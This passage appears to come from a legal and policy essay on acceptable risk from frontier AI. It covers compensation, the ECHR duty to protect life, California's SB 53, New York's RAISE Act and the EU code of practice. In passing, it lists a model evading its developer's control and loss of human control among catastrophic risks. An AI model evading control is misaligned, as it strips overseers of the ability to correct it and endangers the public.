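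When a court awards damages, it also acknowledges that the injurer wronged a particular person, and that acknowledgement matters. A regulator can offer a similar acknowledgement after a breach by finding that a developer endangered the public and requiring it to answer for that. This fits Hayenhjelm's view that exposing people to an avoidable risk already wrongs them, but the regulator has to act while those people are still alive.

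People accept a nuclear plant more readily if they expect to be compensated for an accident. Without that promise, they need other reasons to trust the decision to build it. The Sizewell inquiry let opponents of the plant question its builders at length, and it led the regulator to publish its safety limits. An inquiry into frontier AI could do the same for one country. It would do much less for people abroad, who would have no say in the outcome.

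Nothing really substitutes for repair, because paying everyone exposed to a risk compensates them only for facing it. A regulator that set the same limit for reparable and irreparable harms would therefore be treating repair as worthless.

### The state's duty to protect life

Human rights law is another reason for limits that do not depend on compensation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must protect people from dangerous activities as well as refrain from killing them.

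The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Experts had warned the authorities in 1991 that methane from a rubbish tip in Istanbul could explode and endanger the slum next to it. The authorities took no effective action, and in 1993 an explosion set off a landslide that killed 39 people, including nine members of the applicant's family. A Turkish court fined two mayors the equivalent of less than €10 each and suspended the fines. Another court awarded the applicant compensation, which the authorities had not paid. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew of the danger and failed to act. It also held that when a dangerous activity kills people in this way, the state cannot meet its duty by offering their relatives compensation.

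The same argument applies to AI. Scientists and company executives have warned governments that AI could kill everyone. Private companies develop AI, but governments can regulate them, and no later payment could make up for a failure to act. A government that relied entirely on liability law would therefore be neglecting its duty.

This argument supports a duty to act more strongly than it supports any particular measure. The European court does not require governments to take on an impossible or disproportionate burden, and it usually lets them choose the measures. The warnings about the rubbish tip concerned a specific place and a well-understood gas, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. A government could also answer that it must protect patients who need new medicines.

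The duty is weakest in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The country is not a party to the European Convention, and its Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. An American would therefore find it very hard to use the Constitution to force the government to limit AI.

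### What AI safety laws say about acceptable risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

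HSE and California's SB 53 both single out accidents that kill 50 people, but only HSE sets a limit on how likely such an accident may be. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting a very lenient one and following it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial amount compared with the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand. SB 53 gives victims no new right to damages, so they would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

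New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, but it set no probability threshold. A court would therefore have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, probably by weighing costs and benefits much as Fried predicts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure and does not ban such deployments.

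The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses most directly whether a risk is acceptable. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk for several dangers, including loss of human control, and to say in advance which levels they will accept. They also agree to leave a margin for error and not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

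A company that follows the code could therefore conclude that it must not release a model, which it could never conclude under the feasibility standard. But the company writes the test that its own model has to pass. The EU's AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, but it has no common numerical limit to judge that reasoning against. HSE also expects companies to assess their own risks, but it sets the same upper limit for all of them.

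The EU handles compensation in separate legislation. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, but a new directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to compensate people injured by a defective system, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Under the code, a developer's ability to pay that compensation does not affect whether a risk is acceptable.
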